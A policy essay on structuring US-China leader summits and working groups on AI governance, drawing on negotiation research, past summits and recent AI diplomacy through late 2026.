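Every date in the calendar is also a deadline for the officials preparing for it. In *Diplomatic Momentum* (2022), a chapter from a later edition of his textbook, Berridge distinguishes deadlines that negotiators impose on themselves from external and symbolic ones. An approaching election is an external deadline, and an anniversary or a religious holiday can be a symbolic one. He calls it the "Holy Grail" when two or more coincide. A summit date is self-imposed, so the pressure it creates depends on how much the leaders would mind arriving with nothing agreed.

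Negotiators' handbooks mostly praise deadlines. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari 2010), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, sets out their reasoning. As the date approaches, negotiators drop their bluffs because they soon won't have time to retreat from them, and they lower the minimum they would accept because the alternative is to go home without an agreement. The handbooks also warn that a deadline has no effect if nobody believes in it, and that when everybody does, each side may hold out in the hope that the other will give way at the last minute.

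Bargaining experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, reported in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), confirm that agreements bunch together near the end of the time allowed. In *Bargaining under a deadline* (2003), Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth add that this bunching is far more robust to changes in the set-up than other features of the outcome. They also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the thirty days before the trial and 13 per cent on the day itself.

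Gneezy and colleagues then tested whether a deadline also changes who gains. Two players divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. One player, the proposer, made an offer to the other, the responder. If the responder rejected it, the proposer had to make a better offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a time limit, the responder could keep refusing and got an average of 13.3 tokens in games that ended in agreement. The average fell to 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit, because the proposer could wait until there was no time left for another offer.

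The deadline also led to more failures. Based on the counts Gneezy and colleagues report, about 13 per cent of games without a deadline ended with no agreement, compared with 20 per cent under the three-minute limit and 22 per cent under the one-minute limit. The players were students dividing small sums, so these percentages can't be applied to summits. But the reason for the shift in gains applies to leaders too. A deadline helps whichever side can comfortably make the last offer, and between two governments that is usually the one that minds less about leaving without a deal.

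Other experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes agreement more likely. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies, most of which had found that time pressure increased concessions. The effect on negotiators' strategy was stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and weaker against an inflexible opponent. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) found that the effect also depends on whom the negotiators represent. Under time pressure, people bargaining only for themselves competed less and agreed more often, while those bargaining on behalf of others competed harder and reached more impasses. Heads of government always represent constituents and negotiate complex matters, often with inflexible opponents, so these experiments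 suggest caution about relying on a deadline.

Pinfari looked for the same effects in real peace talks, comparing 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Using fuzzy-set analysis, he scored each episode between 0 and 1 for how well it fitted descriptions such as "under high time pressure" or "involving many issues", then looked for combinations of scores that regularly went with a particular outcome. High time pressure was associated with both broad and limited agreements, but low or no time pressure was consistently associated with agreements that lasted, including in complex negotiations.

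His case studies suggest two explanations. On the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, New Zealand's mediators deliberately set no time limits in 1997, which gave rival rebel factions time to agree among themselves before they dealt with the government. The resulting truce led to the end of the war. A president who needs the agreement of an intelligence agency, a defence ministry and several AI companies has a similar problem. If the summit comes before these groups settle their differences, those that lose out may obstruct the agreement afterwards.

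The second explanation comes from comparing two summits held under severe time pressure. The 1995 talks at Dayton, Ohio, ended the war in Bosnia, while the 2000 talks between Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David failed. Pinfari argues that the pressure at Dayton worked because the negotiators had already settled most of the hard questions, including the status of Sarajevo and the main features of Bosnia's constitution. By the last days, only the line between the two halves of the country remained unsettled. The Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, could also force the Bosnian Serbs to accept terms they disliked. The Camp David talks had no clear agenda, and a wide range of disputes was still open in the final days.

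Pinfari's results don't prove that deadlines make agreements fragile. As he notes, mediators are more likely to use time pressure when agreement looks unlikely, so the negotiations with deadlines may have been harder from the start. Research on summits has the same selection problem. His cases were also mostly wars within states, and mediators took part in the talks. He doesn't recommend abandoning deadlines, but he thinks they work best for narrow questions that don't involve deep issues of principle.

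For most subjects in AI talks, the next summit should be the deadline for a report on what the working group has settled, what it hasn't, and which official is responsible for the delay. The leaders should treat the summit as a deadline for a final decision only when one or two defined choices remain, such as which agency will receive incident reports. They should not announce a signing date while the text still has large gaps.

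Regular meetings also weaken each deadline, since a government that dislikes today's terms can wait six months for better ones. That protects leaders from last-minute concessions, but it becomes a problem if one side keeps postponing the same decision while AI systems improve. Requiring leaders to decide or drop any item that returns to them a third time would limit such delay while still allowing some postponement.

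### The calendars that already exist

Two international forums already bring governments together on AI on dates announced in advance. The older is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts New Delhi as the fourth summit, after Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (Swissinfo, 2026) lists Geneva as the next host, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

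| Summit | Date | Months since the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | |
| Seoul | May 2024 | about 7 |
| Paris | February 2025 | about 9 |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | 12 |
| Geneva (planned) | June 2027 | 16 |

The interval between AI summits has grown every time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate national rules for the most advanced systems. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 16-fold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. At the slower end of the UN panel's range, it would still grow nearly fivefold.

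The subject has changed too, because each host sets its own theme. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes how by 2025 the French organisers had shifted the early focus from safety to practical uses of AI and their economic and social benefits. TIME judged that the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs and advertisements for the host country as diplomatic meetings. That may help companies looking for customers, but a government that raised a safety problem at Bletchley could not count on it being on the agenda two summits later.

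The American and Chinese presidents have never met at a summit in the series. The leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain attended the one in New Delhi, while the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, nonetheless endorsed the final declaration. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, which helps explain why China could endorse it after barely taking part.

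There is some continuity. The Swiss government had arranged the money for 2027 before the New Delhi summit began. In October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met Indian prime minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi and called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Swiss officials also want Geneva to establish "stable and effective processes" for discussing AI governance, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). This aim is sensible, and it suggests they think four summits have not yet produced such processes.

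The second forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN members. Organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The American speaker was a senior adviser in the White House science office. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not provided for any later sessions. The scientific panel that advises the dialogue has a longer mandate, of three years.

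Neither the AI summits nor the UN dialogue can replace meetings between the leaders of rival states. The summits have no settled agenda, although they have future hosts, and the UN dialogue has only one more date set, although its agenda is settled. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. The two powers also hold their own regular meetings without each other. China's annual World AI Conference is the setting for a planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish, and the State Department has held two summits of Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

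The UN panel may be the most useful part of this for a series of bilateral meetings. Its co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they want to keep its evidence out of politics. Neither president would therefore concede anything by reading its annual report. If the leaders met a month or two after each report, they would start from a description of the risks that neither government wrote.

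### Three ways a series can break

The Paris summit of May 1960 collapsed although the leaders had fixed the date well in advance. Dwight Eisenhower, Nikita Khrushchev, Harold Macmillan and Charles de Gaulle were to discuss Berlin and disarmament, and the Western governments hoped that more meetings would follow. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. The US government claimed it was a weather aircraft until Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had the pilot, and Eisenhower accepted responsibility. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but would not apologise, and Khrushchev walked out.

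Khrushchev also proposed postponing the summit for six to eight months, until after the American presidential election, and withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. The two countries' leaders did not hold another summit until Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. However, American, British and Soviet diplomats kept negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva.

The longest gap followed the June 1979 summit in Vienna, where Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on strategic arms. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty. Reagan, a critic of SALT II, then took office, and three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. American and Soviet leaders did not meet again until Reagan and Gorbachev's summit in Geneva in November 1985, almost six and a half years after Vienna.

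Some lower-level contact survived those years. A joint commission kept meeting to deal with complaints about compliance with the arms treaties. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981, but Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and set no date to return. Formal arms talks did not resume until March 1985.

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended a series of military and law-enforcement dialogues with the United States, as well as talks on climate change. The two countries' leaders kept talking. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied such failures as a fellow at the AI governance institute GovAI, compares the suspension to China's earlier withdrawals after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance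 plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

Joe Biden and Xi nevertheless met in Bali in November 2022, and the climate talks resumed. The suspended military talks did not resume until the two men met again in California a year later. In early 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

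The 2022 suspension suggests that technical talks are vulnerable because they are dull. A government that wants to show anger can cancel a meeting of climate officials with almost no harm to itself, whereas refusing to see an American president is a much bigger step. Working groups on AI would be easy to cancel for the same reason.

### Protecting the next meeting

Four measures could have helped in these cases. The table shows how far each was in place.

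| Measure | Paris, 1960 | 1979–1985 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates set before the dispute | Yes, but Khrushchev left | No date for another summit | Several regular dialogues, which China suspended |
| Work below the leaders continues | Test-ban talks went on | Treaty commission kept meeting; missile talks stopped in 1983 | No, China stopped this level first |
| Agreed terms for restarting | None | None | None made public |
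| Ownership that survives a leader | Khrushchev preferred to wait for the next president | Weak on both sides | Not tested, since both leaders stayed |

**Setting dates early** is easy and worth doing. It prevents a series from lapsing because nobody arranges the next meeting, which is roughly what happened after 1979. But as Paris shows, a date won't hold a leader who has decided that attending would be humiliating. A date helps more if governments agree that they can protest in other ways, such as cancelling the dinner and the joint press conference or moving to the neutral city. Leaders need some way to show people at home that they are displeased, and they will stay away if that is the only way available.

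**Working groups that continue when the leaders don't meet** offer better protection, if the leaders say beforehand that the groups will continue. Each group's founding document could state that it will meet on its own schedule whatever happens to the summits. The incident channel should be separate from anything called a dialogue, so that a ministry listing talks to suspend doesn't include it by habit. Neither side can enforce such a promise, but a government that breaks it has to explain why it cut off warnings about dangerous AI systems over an unrelated dispute, and its own security agencies may object.

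A working group that can never be suspended could meet for years without results. Kimmel reports that American sceptics think drawn-out talks suit Beijing because they delay changes to the status quo, and he adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. The leaders can deal with this by giving each group a task and an expiry date, after which it closes unless they renew it. A sudden quarrel would still not suspend the group, but the leaders could let it close if it had failed.

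**Restart terms** are the least demanding protection and the one governments have tried least. While relations are good, the two sides would agree that a postponed meeting moves automatically to the next window in the calendar, that the sherpas will speak within thirty days, and that neither side will demand an apology or a concession as a condition of returning. The Soviet negotiators had no such date in 1983, so returning became a separate political decision. With an automatic date, a leader who wants to resume needs only to stop objecting. A leader who is still furious can ignore the terms, so they probably would not have saved the Paris summit, though they might have shortened the long silence after it.

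**Ownership that survives a change of leader** matters most for AI, because official US-Chinese AI talks have already lapsed once. The two governments met in 2024 under Biden but had not held a second round by the time he left office. Unofficial dialogues continued, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which counted 12 between China and the West. These kept specialists in touch, but the participants could not give instructions to any ministry.

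To avoid another lapse, the founding documents should assign each task to an office rather than to an adviser who will leave with the president. Both sides should keep the same list of open questions so that new officials can see what their predecessors promised. The calendar should also include a meeting within about six months of each American inauguration. A new president should be free to change the agenda but would have to cancel a scheduled meeting to abandon the series, whereas Reagan had none to cancel after 1979.

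## Choosing the agenda and organising the work between meetings

The US and China held only one session of AI talks before the talks lapsed at the end of Biden's term, and it went badly. Biden and Xi had authorised the talks in November 2023 at Woodside, California, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended the session, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, told the newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the conversation to US export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

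The two governments came to Geneva with different aims. An American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* expected an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems, with no deliverables planned. In April 2024, before the talks, the Washington think tank CNAS had warned in *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) that China would want to complain about export controls and the United States about human rights abuses. It added that the governments had made little progress since Woodside in defining the group's purpose. Both sides did air grievances at the talks. The American account, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), includes a complaint about China's misuse of AI.

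Accounts differ on whether the wrong people attended. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who also included Commerce officials. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the council under Biden, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. But the official list of delegates shows that, although a foreign ministry department led the Chinese side, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator also sent people. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both sides lacked technical expertise. The list doesn't show whether the ministries sent engineers or let them speak, and nearly all the published recollections are American. Whoever attended, the delegations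 could have discovered months earlier that they disagreed about the meeting's purpose if they had tried to write an agenda together.

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could settle this because it needed a decision from the two people who command the weapons and hardly any technical work.

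### What belongs in front of the leaders

A matter belongs on the leaders' agenda if it needs a political decision, if several ministries must act and none can instruct the others, or if officials have tried and failed to settle it. Officials should also be able to describe the choice on one page, with the options and the drawbacks of each. If they can't, the matter needs more work before it reaches the leaders. The table applies this test to five subjects.

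| Subject | What leaders should decide | What officials and experts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What kinds of information experts may share | Compare test methods and agree on terms |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Which agencies must cooperate, and who leads them | Identify threats and compare safeguards |
| Incident notification | That agencies must report, and to whom | Set thresholds and staff the contact points |
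| Military use | What the armed forces may not hand over to AI | Define terms and work through scenarios |
| Chip exports | Whether to change the controls, in the economic part of the summit | Handle licences and enforcement in trade talks |

Model testing is mostly work for experts, but Singer (2026) would make it the starting point for talks in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He compares it to crash testing for cars, except that an AI model changes after release as developers update it and users find new abilities. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Leaders can add little on how to run a red team, but they have to set limits on what their experts may do. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment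 requires access to the model itself, and the Asia Society expects many in Washington to hear this as a demand for American technology.

Leaders also need to address misuse by criminals and terrorists, because preventing it involves police, health, intelligence and technology agencies. Xiao proposes specific measures that officials could develop, such as a list of infrastructure that deserves special protection and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The Asia Society considers cyber risks especially sensitive, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure, and sees more promise in discussing biological and nuclear misuse.

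To find out which topics the two countries could discuss despite their quarrels, Kimmel asked thirteen experts to rate twelve possibilities from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Both groups saw value in cooperation, but the former officials thought productive talks more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The sample is tiny and Kimmel recruited much of it from his own contacts, so the ranking is no more than informed advice. The former officials' pessimism still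 deserves weight because they have taken part in such talks.

Incident notification needs a leader's order to start. The remaining work is setting thresholds and duty rosters, and leaders should stay out of it unless the system fails.

Leaders should keep responsibility for military use throughout, since a foreign or technology ministry cannot bind the armed forces. McGuire doubts that there is much to agree on, and suspects that nuclear weapons are the only military capability where both countries would give up AI's advantages. Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further, at least in words. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two leaders, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. "Involved"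 could mean that an officer chooses each target or that he approves a list of hundreds in a minute. Working out which meaning to adopt is a good task for officials, who could then bring the leaders a narrower choice.

Some subjects don't need leaders. Education and labour ministries can cooperate on AI's effects on children and jobs without a summit. Xiao thinks these may be the easiest subjects for the two governments to show goodwill on, and she is probably right, but leaders who spend their meeting on agreeable subjects will have less time for the ones that only they can settle.

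Chip exports meet all three conditions, which is partly why they dominated the conversation in Geneva. Leaders have to discuss them somewhere, but whether to do so together with AI safety is the most disputed question in the design of the talks.

### How much to ask of the talks

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest technical exchange without bargaining. Government experts would meet regularly to share how they identify and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The exchange would exclude export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. It would follow what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which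 each government adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, whether or not the other does the same.

They see the Lima statement as a model for this approach. In their view, neither country kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons as a favour to the other, and only the timing and setting of the announcement needed negotiation. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), also cites American and Soviet cooperation on technology for checking arms agreements, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspection.

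The design suits measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone. A government that learns a better way to stop a model from helping a bomb-maker will want to use it at once. The design works less well for measures that put a country at a disadvantage unless its rival adopts them too, such as delaying a powerful model for three more months of tests. In a purely parallel exchange, neither side can make its commitment conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that limits on release might come up eventually, but only after the two sides have built some trust.

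McGuire also wants talks restricted to safety, but he would combine them with what he calls maximum pressure. In May 2026 he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He also estimated that Chinese producers would make about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms have this year. He argues that as long as Beijing believes it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that might stop it from doing so. If it fell far behind and came to fear American AI, he thinks it would have a reason to accept limits on both countries. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months.

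McGuire doesn't offer to lift sanctions in return for concessions, as a state would in ordinary bargaining, and he would keep export controls out of the dialogue altogether. Under his plan, China would agree because it feared American capability, and would comply because it expected the United States to catch any cheating with its better models. No one has tried this. A government that feels shut out might instead spend heavily on its own chips and cut safety work to save time. And if the American lead did grow to two years, many in Washington would ask why the United States should accept any limits.

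Singer puts more weight on what American experts should keep to themselves. He thinks they should not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He wants officials to work closely with AI companies to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or security information. He also rejects any deal in which the United States relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He is more hopeful now than he was about 2024 because Chinese institutions have begun to invest in safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

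Chinese proposals focus more on protecting the dialogue. Xiao wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also wants researchers to meet online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly without later having trouble with visas or their employers. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly valued the May 2026 summit more for a shared understanding of bottom lines and a dialogue that could last than for any breakthrough.

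The Chinese government seems to take loss of control more seriously than it did in Geneva. In September 2026 its spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning matched private thinking in Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). The same week, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing may well both fear the technology and suspect American motives. Sullivan also thinks Beijing feels more urgency now, though he remembers that in 2023 Xi and his foreign minister expected a long process.

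### Does linkage buy concessions or sink the talks?

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. The Americans quoted here agree more than their titles suggest. MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire and Singer all oppose trading chips for safety promises, and Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks where the two governments already discuss them. McGuire and Xiao disagree about whether pressure outside the talks helps or harms them. McGuire expects tighter controls to make China more willing to accept limits eventually, while Xiao expects new restrictions to erode the confidence that technical work needs.

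The record since 2022 doesn't strongly support either prediction. The United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, weeks before Woodside. China still agreed to talks, came to Geneva, and joined the statement in Lima, so export controls do not automatically end a dialogue. The controls didn't obviously win concessions either, since the Lima statement required little of China and the Geneva session produced nothing comparable. China has also used linkage itself, suspending separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

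The pattern continued in November 2026. Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the presidents still discussed AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip disputes remained unresolved despite the warm tone.

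The damage may be hard to see in leaders' meetings, though, because a president has many reasons to attend a summit. A ministry can show its displeasure by sending a junior official to the next working session or having him read out a prepared statement. One could judge between the two views by comparing working-level talks before and after a new restriction. If pressure works, China should make a major concession that it used to refuse, such as showing results from tests of its own strongest models. If pressure undermines the talks, the working groups should start to miss meetings or drop hard questions.

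Until there is better evidence, the safer choice is to keep chips out of the AI working groups and make no promise to freeze the controls. Xiao's request about timing deserves separate consideration because it is a smaller concession. If leaders met every six months and each government announced no new technology restrictions in the thirty days before a summit, the pause would cover about sixty days a year and delay any restriction by a month at most. Americans who suspect China of using talks to gain time would object even to that, and their objection would have some merit if the pause started to get longer. A weaker version would let either side act at any time but require its sherpa to warn the other side a day ahead and explain why.

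AI and trade are hard to keep apart because the same people handle both. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led about eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September 2026, with their senior trade officials beside them, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. The agenda included tariffs, rare earths and AI. Chinese state media likewise placed the AI exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). A negotiator on a deadline to close a soybean deal will be tempted to neglect a safety question. Each side should therefore appoint a deputy who works only on AI and who can warn the sherpa in writing when the trade talks are about to affect that work.

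### Who should do the work

The sherpa needs direct access to the leader. If he has to go through another minister, he may wait weeks for an answer to a simple question, and his counterpart will start looking for someone more senior. Bessent has this access, and the Asia Society expects him to coordinate the American side. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and his small staff is already running a trade negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander mention rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also has authority over the internet regulator. Cai would have ample authority but would need technical experts with him, and the Americans would have to send someone of equal rank.

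A sherpa first has to negotiate within their own government. A week before the September summit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. A sherpa who cannot settle such a disagreement should take it to the president before the summit, so that the advisers who lose the argument lose it in private.

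Below the sherpa, each government has to bring together people who understand the models and people who can give orders. The Asia Society uses the same term as Xiao, the "expertise-authority gap", but applies it within each government. The table shows only the main agencies in its account.

| What the talks need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to test models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); nuclear laboratories of the Energy Department | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
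| Authority over security | National Security Agency; the White House cyber office; the cybersecurity agency CISA | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
| Authority over industry | Commerce Department | Planning commission; industry ministry; internet regulator |
| Conduct of diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; He Lifeng's trade team |
| Access to the leader | Treasury secretary | Cai Qi; vice premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |

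CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience of testing frontier models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The nuclear laboratories have a narrower but more secure role. Since April 2024 they have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a wider system of classified tests, with up to thirty days of government access before release, but companies can still decline to take part.

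China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts present abroad as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, is a network that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of the stronger institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The internet regulator decides which AI services may reach the public, but its top priority is controlling information. The Foreign Ministry usually speaks for China in international forums but has no authority over the other bodies.

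The Asia Society blames these gaps for the collapse of the Geneva talks, arguing that the leaders' endorsement produced a channel but not a lasting process. The gaps are only part of the explanation, since Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. A well-staffed working group might have continued quietly for a while, but probably not through more than a year of indifference from leaders.

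Each government could name a lead agency for each working group instead of looking for one agency to cover everything. CAISI could lead on testing for the United States, alongside a Chinese laboratory with written authority from a ministry. The Energy Department would be a better lead on nuclear misuse. The choice of agency also affects how a government treats a subject. An arms-control bureau will look for limits and ways to check them, while a trade office will look for something to exchange. In 2024 neither government put its arms-control officials in charge.

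Companies should be involved because they build and test the models, and because incident reports will usually start with them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes the proposed notification system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. But companies also have money at stake. A laboratory might support a testing standard that its competitors can't afford, or advise against sharing something mainly because it is embarrassing. Companies should help their own governments prepare, and should send specialists to technical sessions where both delegations want them, but officials should make the commitments. Kimmel suggests a public call for comments as an inexpensive way to hear from more than the largest firms. Washington issued one in 2026 for a planned US-Chinese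 Board of Trade.

The last element is a **written list of tasks due before the next summit**. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks, but the session in New York took place four months later, just four days before the leaders met again. That left almost no time to test an idea or consult a ministry. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel. At the end of each meeting, the leaders could approve a list like the invented example below.

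| Task | Due | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests for help with biological weapons | Month 2 | Both sides sign a note on where their methods differ, without disclosing prompts or biological data |
| Define "serious incident" | Month 3 | Both sides classify the same ten imaginary cases, and list the ones they disagree about |
| Name contact points | Month 3 | Each side has a named office and a deputy, and a test message gets an answer |
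| Propose infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks should spare | Month 5 | The sherpas have one text, with no more than two open points |

Each task would also have one named official on each side. The second task addresses a problem that diplomats often leave until too late, which is that two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Kimmel points out, for example, that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protecting users, or to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. The governments will discover such differences quickly if they have to decide whether ten specific accidents count.

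The sherpas should meet about a month before the summit, remove the agenda items that officials have settled, and send the leaders only those on which officials are stuck. Foreign ministers can also do this, as George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze did between the Reagan-Gorbachev summits.

### Two standing structures that worked under leaders

The United States and a former or future rival have twice built large permanent structures to support their summits. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin created a joint commission in Vancouver in April 1993, usually known by the names of its chairmen, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao set up the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue in London in April 2009.

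| | Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission | Strategic and Economic Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About every six months, with ten sessions from 1993 to 1998 | Once a year, with eight rounds from 2009 to 2016 |
| Chairs | Vice president and prime minister | Secretaries of state and the treasury; a vice premier and a state councillor |
| Size | Eight standing committees in its later years | Two tracks with many subgroups; nearly 200 American officials travelled to Beijing in 2010 |
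| Main results | Joint work on the space station; an agreement to close plutonium reactors | Cooperation on climate; a restart of investment treaty talks |
| Main faults | Dependence on two people; a secret arms deal that failed | Long lists of small promises; weak follow-up |

The commission's great strength was that its chairmen could overrule ministries. Gore's national security adviser, Leon Fuerth, ran the American side and had direct access to the vice president. Within months the two countries had agreed to bring Russia into the space station programme, so NASA and its Russian counterpart had to redesign much of their work around each other. In June 1994 Gore and Chernomyrdin signed an agreement to close Russia's remaining plutonium-producing reactors by 2000. But those reactors heated nearby cities, and replacing the heat took much longer than the chairmen had allowed, so the last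 one did not close until 2010.

A commission whose authority rests on two people can easily lose it. Yeltsin dismissed Chernomyrdin in March 1998, less than two weeks after the tenth session. A year later his second successor, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington for a session when he learned that NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia, and he turned his plane around over the Atlantic. The commission met again that summer, but the administration of George W. Bush let it lapse in 2001.

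The chairmen's closeness also let them make a promise that others could not check. In a confidential document of June 1995, Chernomyrdin promised that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish its existing deliveries by the end of 1999. Russia missed the deadline. The document leaked during the 2000 American election campaign, Gore's opponents attacked him for the secrecy, and Russia withdrew the promise soon afterwards. An AI task list can be confidential too, but someone outside the sherpas' offices should see it and report whether officials have done the work.

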